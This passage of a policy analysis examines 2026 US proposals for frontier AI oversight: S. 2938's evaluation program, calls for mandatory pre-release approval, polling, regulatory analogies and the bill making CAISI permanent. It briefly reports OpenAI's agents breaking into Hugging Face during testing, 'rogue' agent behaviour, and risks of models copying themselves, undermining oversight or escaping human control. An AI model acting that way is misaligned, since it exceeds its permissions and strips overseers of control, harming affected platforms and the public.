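Press accounts differed on whether the bill's evaluation requirement amounts to government approval. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a developer could not deploy a model until it met "required safety criteria". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* likewise referred to "testing and approval before deployment". But FedScoop described a duty to submit product information, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* a duty to submit models for testing.

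The bill's ban on release depends entirely on whether the developer has participated and supplied what the department requested. The bill contains no approval step, sets no safety criteria that a model must meet, and gives the secretary no power to reject a model because of its test results. The "safety criteria" Nextgov refers to are the materials a developer hands over and the tests the department runs.

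It is less clear whether a developer must wait for the tests to finish, because the bill does not define "participate". On the looser reading, a developer participates by enrolling, cooperating and handing over materials, and may release its model while testing continues. On the stricter reading, it must complete the tests before release.

| | Participating means cooperating | Participating means completing the tests |
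|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | The developer releases the model lawfully. | The developer breaks the law if it releases the model, and the daily fine begins. |
| Day 40 | The testers report the serious cyber risk. The developer owes nothing and need not fix the flaw. | The testers report the risk. The developer owes at least $10 million for ten days, but the model can now stay on the market with the flaw unfixed. |

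The looser reading fits the text better. The program is supposed to "offer" testing, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing it, which would be a strange omission if every release had to wait for it. The sponsors' press release describes the duty as submitting product information before deployment. Still, a cautious company might hold a model back for fear of a fine with no upper limit.

On either reading, the testers' warning on day 40 has no legal effect on the release. Like OpenAI's plan, the bill would require developers to take part in testing without giving the government a veto. The main differences are that OpenAI's plan would give the testers a deadline and make the findings public, while the bill would let the government demand the weights and would specify the fine.

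The missing deadline could still let the department hold up a release. If it asked on day 29 for all the data used to train the example model, the developer couldn't lawfully release the model the next day without first delivering the data, and the department could then ask for something else. The materials must be "necessary to carry out the program", but the program covers such broad subjects that this could justify many requests. A secretary could use such requests to stall a particular company, at least until a court stepped in. Congress could remove most of this power by listing the materials in advance and setting a date after which further requests could not delay a release.

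### Licensing as a later question

Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results, and update it at least once a year. The secretary would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", which would revive the licensing idea from 2023. The secretary would also have to propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and say whether a new office or agency is needed.

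The schedule is tight. If the department took the full 90 days to open the program, it would have 270 days to test models and use the results to recommend how to regulate the industry. Congress would then have to pass another law before any licensing could begin. The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

Staff would also assess whether AI could reach "artificial superintelligence", which the bill defines as AI that can work on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. If this seemed likely, they would develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization", though the bill does not authorize the government to take over a company.

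Chemical Facility Security News concluded that the department would have no formal regulatory power, but called the combination of compulsory disclosure and fines "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become an active one. The bill makes that outcome easier by requiring the department to draft the next stage, but it is not certain, because the next stage needs a separate vote in Congress.

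### Supporters and critics

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, welcomed the bill on its introduction. Its president, Brad Carson, called it "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails" (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). Carson contrasted the bill with Congress's debate earlier in 2025 over whether to do away with AI regulation altogether.

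An author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, endorsed the bill in more detail. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives the author's personal views, praises the bill for requiring disclosure before deployment and for treating superintelligence as a real possibility. The author saw the program as a proof of concept that could prepare the government for stronger measures, and wanted the permanent plan to also cover international agreements. Without them, a law limited to American commerce would do little about superintelligence built elsewhere.

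MIRI's main criticism is that the bill requires no disclosure before a company starts training a model or begins using it internally. A model can be dangerous during training or internal use, before the ban on deployment applies.

The bill may reach a little further than this criticism suggests. The duty to participate is separate from the ban, and the definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run, so the secretary could try to demand information about an unreleased model. But the bill defines a covered model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could argue that a model still in training is not covered. The secretary would also have to know that the model existed, because developers hand over materials only on request. MIRI's proposal for automatic disclosure would solve both problems.

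Libertarian critics thought the bill went much too far. Reason argued that the time and money developers would spend "bubble-wrapping their tools" could otherwise help keep the United States ahead in AI. It did not estimate the cost, and on the looser reading the bill need not delay a cooperative developer at all. Reason also quoted Dean Ball, who later called OpenAI's blueprint reasonable, describing the bill as "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Ball was wrong about the test results, which cannot stop a release, but the open-ended requests for materials give his description some basis.

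Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included an Energy Department evaluation program with the same name as the one in S. 2938 in a much larger 2026 draft, the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, which would also have given CAISI a permanent basis in law. The Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball was a senior fellow, criticized the program in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster*. It agreed that the government needed the capacity to evaluate frontier models, but found it strange to create a second program in the Energy Department, within 90 days and with no additional money. The complaint about money applies equally to S. 2938, as does the complaint about duplication, since CAISI would continue its voluntary work while the Energy Department ran the compulsory program.

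### The push for a vote in September 2026

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026, LegisLetter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938* listed no further action and only two cosponsors, Blumenthal and a Republican from Tennessee. Hawley was not on the committee, so he could not push for the bill from inside it.

Events in the summer gave the sponsors a new chance to press their case. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in September current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. On 9 September Hawley, who chaired a Senate subcommittee examining the breach, wrote to Altman. According to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), he accused OpenAI of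 being "reckless" by continuing its tests after it detected rogue behavior, and demanded answers to 16 questions by 1 October.

Hawley and Blumenthal then asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter: "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." They argued that the agents' attacks had removed any doubt about the damage such systems could do. But the breach happened during OpenAI's own testing, and their ban takes effect only when a developer releases a model, so the argument supports federal testing in general better than it supports the ban.

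Hawley made a modest case for mandatory testing. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he welcomed the testing that the administration was already doing informally, and added, "I'd like to put a little more process around it and firm it up". He wanted to be sure that the testing would continue. This aim was narrower than the licensing he had favored in 2023, and closer to what the bill would do.

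The day after Roll Call published those remarks, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders asking for more than the bill offered. They called for binding safety standards set by the government, independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment, and freedom for states to go beyond federal rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). S. 2938 has no preemption clause, so it would at least have met the last condition.

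Republican leaders showed little interest in a vote. House Speaker Johnson said of the AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," and planned no action before the House recessed until after the November elections. President Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee that held S. 2938, were working on a different AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, told reporters he did not see any AI proposal reaching a vote. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Senator Kennedy thought passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably also in the weeks after them.

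Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September, a year after introducing S. 2938. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Blumenthal urged support for the bill, while Hawley promoted a planned bill on companies' liability for their agents. Most other Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, recommended requiring evaluations during development and internal use, which would have filled the gap MIRI had pointed out ten months earlier.

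S. 2938 had not become law by early December 2026, and there was no report of a committee vote on it. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described a range of AI bills as still in committee while members planned for the new Congress in January, when Democrats would take control of both chambers. Bills do not carry over from one Congress to the next, so the sponsors of S. 2938 will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it in the last weeks of the session.

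## The campaign for mandatory approval, and the arguments for and against it

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let a developer release a model that did badly in its tests, as long as the developer had cooperated. In May 2026 a group of President Trump's conservative allies asked for a stricter rule requiring government approval before the release of a dangerous model.

### The Humans First letter

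Humans First, which describes itself as a conservative social movement, sent Trump a letter with more than 60 signatures on Friday, 15 May. The signers supported "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier AI systems" before deployment (Washington Examiner, *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, 2026). Axios' *Scoop*, the first report on the letter, quotes Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of the *War Room* podcast, as saying "we must have mandatory testing and government approval."

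Amy Kremer, a longtime Tea Party activist, signed as chair of Humans First. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller. About three dozen signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The signers included established campaigners on AI risk as well as religious and populist conservatives, who also feared for children, workers and the American "way of life".

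The signers compared frontier AI with nuclear materials, which are "strictly controlled", and aviation systems, which "undergo rigorous certification". They wanted "the same seriousness and care" for AI systems that could help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes them as writing that "no private corporation should have unilateral authority" to deploy technology that could profoundly affect national security without meaningful evaluation and safeguards.

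The demand covers only "potentially dangerous" frontier models, so somebody has to decide which models qualify. If developers decided, they could avoid review by calling their own models safe, and if officials decided, they would have to screen every model first.

The signers wanted Trump to act by executive order. A president can direct federal agencies and set terms for federal contracts, but normally needs a law from Congress to bar a private company from releasing a product. The White House was also moving away from mandatory approval, and Axios noted that even officials who favored testing had backed off the idea.

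### A "greenlight" for federal contractors

Four days before the Humans First letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent Trump a more detailed plan that would give the government less power. The group's president, Brad Carson, wanted to replace voluntary oversight with "structured pre-deployment assurance".

The plan would cover developers rather than individual models. A company would be covered if it had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or if it developed frontier models and earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Carson argued that any threshold based on a model's characteristics could soon be out of date, because a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and the computing power behind it. He cited *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ketan Ramakrishnan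 and Dean Ball, who had criticized S. 2938 as a veto point.

The reviews would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They might later cover other risks, such as models that copy themselves or undermine human oversight. CAISI would provide technical advice and test methods until Congress could create a dedicated agency.

Carson proposed to enforce this mainly through federal contracts, which a developer could hold only after completing the evaluation and receiving "a greenlight for release". Developers would also have to report on cyber and weapons risks under the Defense Production Act, which the government uses to secure industry's help with national defense. Eventually a permanent office in the Commerce Department would fine companies for "administrative non-compliance" and refer deliberate violations to the Justice Department or the Federal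 Trade Commission.

The greenlight is a form of approval, but it would bind only companies that want to work for the government. Carson did not ask for a general power to forbid or stop a public release. In the running example, the developer could release its model to the public on day 30 if it was willing to go without federal contracts. After the testers reported the cyber risk on day 40, they could withhold the greenlight until the developer fixed the problem. OpenAI's purchasing rule is weaker because a finished evaluation would satisfy it, whatever the testers found.

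Some phrases in the letter suggest a broader power. Carson wrote about "pre-release gates" and reviewing risks "before deployment is approved". Rocco's summary for the group, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, describes "mandatory testing" and contracts that depend on "passing security reviews". Together, these requirements amount to mandatory evaluation for all large developers and approval for federal contractors. In September, the group went further and joined the call for binding safety standards.

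### What voters said they wanted

Public opinion largely favored the campaigners, although voters were more certain about testing models and stopping dangerous ones than about requiring government approval.

On 22 May the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, released a poll of Republican voters. Kahn's Fortune article *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) reports that 79% wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The article does not give the sample size or the exact questions. Blocking may have been more popular than testing because the blocking question concerned only models that pose a threat, while the testing question concerned models in general. The institute also had its own position on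 the issue. One of its staff had signed the Humans First letter, and its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) had highlighted the public's preference for oversight like that of medicines.

Two other surveys make the figures easier to interpret. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted by Morning Consult, surveyed 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults of all parties on 18 and 19 June. Verasight, a polling company, sponsored the survey itself.

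| Sponsor | Who answered | Testing or review before release | Power to block or delay a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Republican voters | 79% | 87% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 750 Republican voters | 71% | 81% |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults | 89% | 80% |

The question wording differs between rows. The 71% chose testing "required by law" over voluntary testing and no testing, while Verasight's 89% supported review by an independent third party, which need not be the government. The 81% answered a question that assumed national security experts had already found a serious cyber or biological threat. Still, about four in five people in the independent poll also supported a blocking power, so the institute's sponsorship does not seem to explain its result.

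Support for mandatory approval is harder to measure. When Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Republicans to choose between two policies, 50% preferred a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) review of new medicines, and 41% preferred a rule that the government "must approve" AI systems before release. But the FDA's review ends in approval or refusal, so the two answers overlap. A voter who wanted compulsory tests without a government veto had no clear option except "neither", which 9% chose.

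Support for federal oversight also varied with question wording in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. It ranged from 59% for national security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Respondents preferred a formal review "like new drugs" to a light-touch approach by 68% to 20%.

Verasight came closest to the underlying question when it asked who should have the final say if the government and an AI company disagree about safety. Among respondents, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they did not know enough to answer.

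Broader polls also show support for regulating AI. In a Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters, taken as the Humans First letter came out, 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But slightly more assigned a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation to the tech industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%), according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, up from 53% a few months earlier. A lawmaker could fairly cite these polls in support of compulsory testing and a power to block releases, but they are weaker evidence that the public wants every frontier model to need approval before release.

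### Harm that cannot be undone, and who should judge the risk

Supporters of approval worry most that a model will cause irreversible harm before the government can order it withdrawn. This argument is strongest for models with downloadable weights, since a company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it or switch it off. Congress could therefore require approval only for publishing weights and rely on a blocking power for everything else. That would be risky if someone could do serious harm with a hosted model before officials noticed.

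Requiring approval before release also does nothing about models that reach users by other routes. Carson pointed out that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos in April, although Anthropic had never released it generally, and called pre-release gates "necessary but insufficient". He wanted developers to report serious incidents whether or not they had released the model involved. An American approval rule could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights at home, as Moonshot AI planned to do with Kimi K3.

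A developer that judges its own model has a conflict of interest, because it earns the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the risk. Many voters share this concern. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 74% of adults in a September Quinnipiac University poll said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

Opponents of approval can reply that independent testers would remove much of the conflict of interest without giving officials control of the release. Outside testing and publication of the results would help a great deal if companies run weak tests or hide bad results, but they would not be enough if a company would release a dangerous model even after an honest test, because someone would need the power to stop it.

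### How far the drug, aircraft and nuclear comparisons hold

Drug approval is the most popular comparison. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, used it in May when he suggested a licensing system for AI. The comparison works well in one respect, because the burden of proof is on the drug company, which has to show the FDA that its product is acceptable before selling it. The case for review before release may be even stronger for AI, because a patient can weigh a drug's risks before taking it, while the victim of a cyberattack never agreed to the release of the model used in it.

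The comparison fits testing less well. Drug companies run their own clinical trials, and the FDA checks the results against the drug's intended use. A general-purpose model has no single use, so a reviewer cannot weigh its benefits against its risks in the same way. AI developers also keep updating their models, whereas a drug's chemical composition stays the same.

Drug review also takes much longer than the gap between AI model releases can be. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, after trials that usually take years. OpenAI published GPT-5.5's system card on 23 April 2026 and had opened its GPT-5.6 models to the public by 9 July, about eleven weeks later.

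Aircraft certification is a better precedent for regulating updates to AI models. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design, and a manufacturer needs further approval for major changes. But engineers understand why an airplane flies and can calculate how much load a wing will bear, while AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting everything a model can do.

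The FAA's history also shows that an approval system can still rely on self-assessment. The agency delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, because the manufacturers have the expertise. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX under this system, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators could at least ground every plane afterward, whereas they could not withdraw every copy of a model's weights.

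The nuclear comparison supports a different rule from the one Humans First asked for. Governments control who may possess nuclear material as well as who may sell it. A similar rule for AI would cover models during training and internal use, and would require companies to protect the weights from theft. But uranium is scarce and hard to process, while anyone with enough storage can copy a model's weights in minutes or hours.

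### Whether a test can support a yes or a no

An approval rule relies on tests to detect dangerous abilities, and a small test can easily miss one. GPT-5.5 completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If a model's true success rate is 10% and each attempt is independent, the chance that all ten attempts fail, and that a regulator relying on them misses the ability, is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With thirty attempts, the chance falls to about 4%.

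More attempts cannot solve the other difficulties. Someone may later build better software around the model and get more out of it than the testers did, so an approval can go out of date even if the model has not changed. The field also lacks agreed tests. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar et al., 2025) found widespread safety gaps in ten language models, and Carson cited it as a reason to develop standard evaluations. The lack of agreed tests is also a reason to hesitate before making releases depend on testing.

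Supporters of approval can answer that imperfect tests do not make release the safer choice. Suppose a delay would do harm D to society, releasing a dangerous model would do harm H, and the probability that the model is dangerous is p. If the delay would prevent H, it is worthwhile when p × H is greater than D. If H is a thousand times D, a probability just over 0.1% is enough.

But no existing test can show that the risk of catastrophic misuse is below 0.1%, so a regulator who followed this reasoning strictly might never approve anything. The losses from delay would also grow the longer it lasted. An approval law therefore needs a realistic standard for approval, perhaps one based on the strength of a developer's safeguards as well as on what the model can do. Mandatory evaluation would let testers gain experience before Congress made release depend on their findings, but developers could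 ignore a clear warning in the meantime.

### Delay, China and the advantage of large companies

Trump made the competition argument on 21 May, when he postponed an order on voluntary testing. He said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. His former AI adviser David Sacks had warned him that even voluntary vetting could act as a licensing system and slow releases.

How much harm a review does depends on how long it lasts and what the developer can do while waiting. In the running example, approval delays the release by ten days plus the time needed to fix the flaw. The developer can meanwhile keep training its next model, so the rule delays sales more than research. A review lasting many months would do much more harm, because sales help pay for research and customers would go without useful tools. Some of those customers defend computer systems, as Anthropic's partners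 did when they used Mythos to find flaws before attackers could.

In July, Kimi K3 scored well below the best American models on the British institute's network attack test. The score does not measure how many months separate the two countries, but the gap makes it unlikely that the United States would lose its lead in this area because of a review lasting a few weeks.

The public seems willing to accept some delay. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety before innovation, but 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal noted that it was unclear how people ranked the two. In an earlier Fox News poll that offered a direct choice, about eight in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025).

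Clear rules could also help American companies compete, because their customers would know what to expect. In a letter that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in August, senators argued that "a clear public framework" was necessary to preserve American leadership in AI and to give industry and allies confidence. Senators could make this argument without favoring mandatory approval, and an approval process without firm deadlines would not provide that confidence.

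A related objection is that mandatory approval protects the companies that are already ahead. OpenAI or Google can pay for lawyers and secure testing facilities, and absorb a month of lost sales, more easily than a new competitor can. Carson's spending and revenue thresholds would exempt small developers from these costs. But a company that spent $90 million on computing and had little revenue would also be exempt, even if it built a dangerous model. A lower threshold would cover more such models but impose the costs on more small companies.

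Large companies could also influence the standards. In Verasight's poll, 43% of respondents thought the industry's proposed regulations were mainly for the companies' own benefit, and 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public. The companies disagreed about whether oversight would help them. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support for the voluntary order that Trump postponed, while Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies also develop advanced models, lobbied against it.

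### Free speech and political abuse

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before publication. A rule requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model could face a challenge on this ground. The outcome would depend partly on whether judges treat publishing a model as speech or as supplying a tool.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, raised a similar question in the 1990s, when he wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without an export license. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the ruling did not become a binding precedent. The panel relied on the fact that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas.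 A developer could make the same argument about the code used to train a model, but it would be harder to make about the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation.

Even if a court treated a release as speech, some forms of review might survive. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film licensing system because it lacked safeguards against censorship. The Court said that the censor must carry the burden of proof, that any restraint before a judge's ruling must be brief, and that the court must decide quickly. An AI law with these safeguards would be closer to a power to block releases than to the approval Humans First wanted, because the government would have to prove its case. A law limited to dangerous abilities, such as helping an attacker break into a power grid, would also be easier to defend than one that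 let officials judge the political views in a model's output. FIRE (2026), a free-speech organization, has warned lawmakers against AI laws "that prevent Americans from criticizing those in power".

An official could also misuse an approval power to reward or punish a company. Earlier in 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic sued. The White House later blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, citing national security. According to Kahn, it did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable as Mythos. Officials may have had good reasons for the difference, but without a public standard, outsiders could not tell whether the decisions were based on security or politics.

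Carson anticipated this problem and proposed that reviewers step aside if their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. He also proposed that the government publish its methods and findings, except where they would reveal trade secrets or endanger the public. Congress would receive regular reports, and its auditors at the Government Accountability Office could examine the program. These safeguards would make abuse easier to discover, but recusing a few reviewers would not help much if the pressure came from the president.

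An approval requirement also makes abuse harder to challenge, because an official can hold up a release by not deciding, whereas a blocking order gives the developer a decision to contest in court.

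## The bill to make CAISI permanent, and the money for it

Members of Congress who disagreed about giving officials power over a model's release agreed much more easily that the government should get better at testing. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law. Obernolte had introduced the bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, a week earlier. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, was among the first cosponsors. Obernolte's broader draft with Lori Trahan would also write the center into law.

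CAISI currently depends on the support of the administration in office. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and again in September 2026, and could close it without congressional approval. The bill would end that uncertainty, though not permanently, because the law would expire five years after enactment. It would also rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the abbreviation CAISI.

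### Duties without powers

The House Science Committee worked from the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a replacement text that Obernolte offered. The text gives the commerce secretary 60 days to set up the center inside NIST and three months to appoint a director.

The director would evaluate AI systems for risks to national and economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The center would examine how well systems resist jailbreaks, tampering and "model extraction", in which an attacker copies a model's abilities by querying it many times. It would compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries, a legal category that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would also help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards.

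The bill leaves the center to define the systems it covers, instead of setting a computing threshold as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does. The center would publish its definition within 180 days, based on the systems' characteristics and capabilities, and could update it without going back to Congress. Lawmakers can allow this flexibility because the definition imposes no duty on anyone. Developers would still hand over models only under voluntary agreements, and the bill gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

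The bill would therefore change little for the example model, except that the testers could more easily take their day 40 warning to the White House. The director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This access may matter more than it seems, since it could lead to the same kind of informal pressure that the administration used that summer to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

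The bill protects the center's existence better than its independence. The director has no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The bill makes publishing test results optional, so it would not have prevented the administration's reported decision in June to stop CAISI from publishing on the capabilities of leading models. It requires a yearly report to Congress on the center's budget, its staffing gaps and the new capabilities the center expects AI systems to acquire. It allows, but does not require, the secretary to study whether to move the center out of NIST and what further authority it should have.

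At the markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill, members gave the center work on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models reach their outputs, and assessments of how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own, according to the House Science Committee's record. The last of these is close to the self-improvement that OpenAI wanted the government to track. None of the successful amendments added money. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, withdrew her amendment on child safety assessments.

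### A shield for what companies share

One short clause could affect later AI laws more than the rest of the bill. The bill would exempt information that a company gives the center from public records requests, and the center could publish it only with the company's consent. The bill would also bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using the information "to regulate an activity" of the company related to that information.

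A rule of this kind makes sense because a company that volunteers its models and security records will share less if a regulator can use them against it. Aviation has had a similar rule since the 1970s. Pilots and other aviation workers report their mistakes to a program run by NASA, and the FAA agrees not to use the reports for enforcement. But the FAA makes exceptions for accidents and crimes, while the House bill has none.

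The clause's scope is also unclear. Suppose the developer of the example model gives CAISI its internal security logs, and California later investigates the company under its frontier AI law. On a narrow reading, California may not use CAISI's copy but can still demand the logs from the company. On a broad reading, California may not use the logs no matter how it gets them, so a company could protect an embarrassing document by sending it to CAISI first. It is also unclear whether CAISI's own finding on day 40 counts as information the company provided, since the testers produced it themselves but needed the company's model to do so.

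Congress could fix this by stating that governments may still use whatever they obtain independently. As written, the clause would be an obstacle for anyone who sees voluntary testing as a first step toward regulation, because a later law that made release depend on CAISI's tests would have to repeal or override it.

### $20 million or $100 million a year

The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in total. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

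Obernolte thought his own bill's figure was "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, or $600 million over the six years. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed and that the right amount should be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin went further and said that funding should "perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments". But he did not want the figure to "undermine future progress on the bill", presumably because a larger amount could lose it votes.

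The committee approved the lower figure even though its chairman and the bill's sponsor both supported more money. The difference was partly symbolic at this stage, because the appropriations committees decide each year how much CAISI gets. They can give it less than the authorized amount, or nothing, and they have been funding it without any law that establishes it by name.

A low authorization could even do some harm, because House rules let members object to spending above an authorized level, although the House often waives those rules. The $20 million authorization is also less than the Trump administration requested for CAISI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $27 million, which is the existing base of $11 million plus an increase of $16 million.

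| Funding level | Per year | Over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation, if Congress repeated it | up to $10 million | up to $60 million |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | $120 million |
| Administration's 2027 request, if Congress repeated it | $27 million | $162 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | $600 million |

The bill's six-year total is slightly too high in practice because of the expiry date. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the center's legal basis would end in December 2031, less than three months into fiscal 2032.

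Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap of 15 "critical technical experts". The secretary could hire these experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000. The center could hire any number of other staff on ordinary terms. The experts' salaries would total at most about $4.5 million, which the center could afford on $20 million a year. On $100 million, the cap would be a serious problem, because the center could not spend most of the new money on the specialists who are hardest to recruit.

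### What the appropriators have offered

For fiscal 2026, Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research but "up to" $10 million of NIST's AI money to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. NIST could therefore lawfully spend less than $10 million on CAISI.

Money can also arrive late. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that on 16 June, more than eight months into the fiscal year, the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's plan for spending its 2026 appropriation. A testing center has trouble hiring people or renting computers when it gets its money in the last months of the fiscal year.

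The administration's fiscal 2027 request would cut NIST's budget from $1.847 billion to $854 million, though much of the difference comes from dropping one-time projects that members of Congress had added. The $16 million for CAISI was the only program increase in the request. NIST's biotechnology program would lose 35% of its budget and its cybersecurity program about 5%. CAISI tests models for biological and cyber risks, so it might well want to borrow experts from both programs.

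The House Appropriations Committee was more generous to NIST as a whole. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would give the agency $1.3 billion, 29.6% less than in 2026. The committee's summary has no separate figure for CAISI. The committee's Democrats put NIST's research budget, excluding community projects, at $725 million, which is $119 million below 2026 and almost exactly what the administration requested. If CAISI received its full increase from that budget, the rest of NIST's research would have to shrink by about $135 million.

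The Senate bill provides $81 billion for all the agencies it covers, compared with $77 billion in the House bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing funding bills on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

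By early December the two chambers had not agreed on final amounts. According to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a stopgap law was keeping the government open until 11 December. Under a stopgap, agencies normally continue at the previous year's funding rate, so CAISI had not yet received any of the increase, despite the announcements, hearings and unanimous vote of 2026.

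No floor vote on H.R. 9363 had been reported by early December, and the bill will lapse in January if Congress does not pass it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, hoped the House would take up the committee's AI bills before the end of this Congress, according to her office. A Senate bill, S. 3952, has its own section on CAISI, so the two chambers would also have to agree on one version.

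### What a bigger budget would buy

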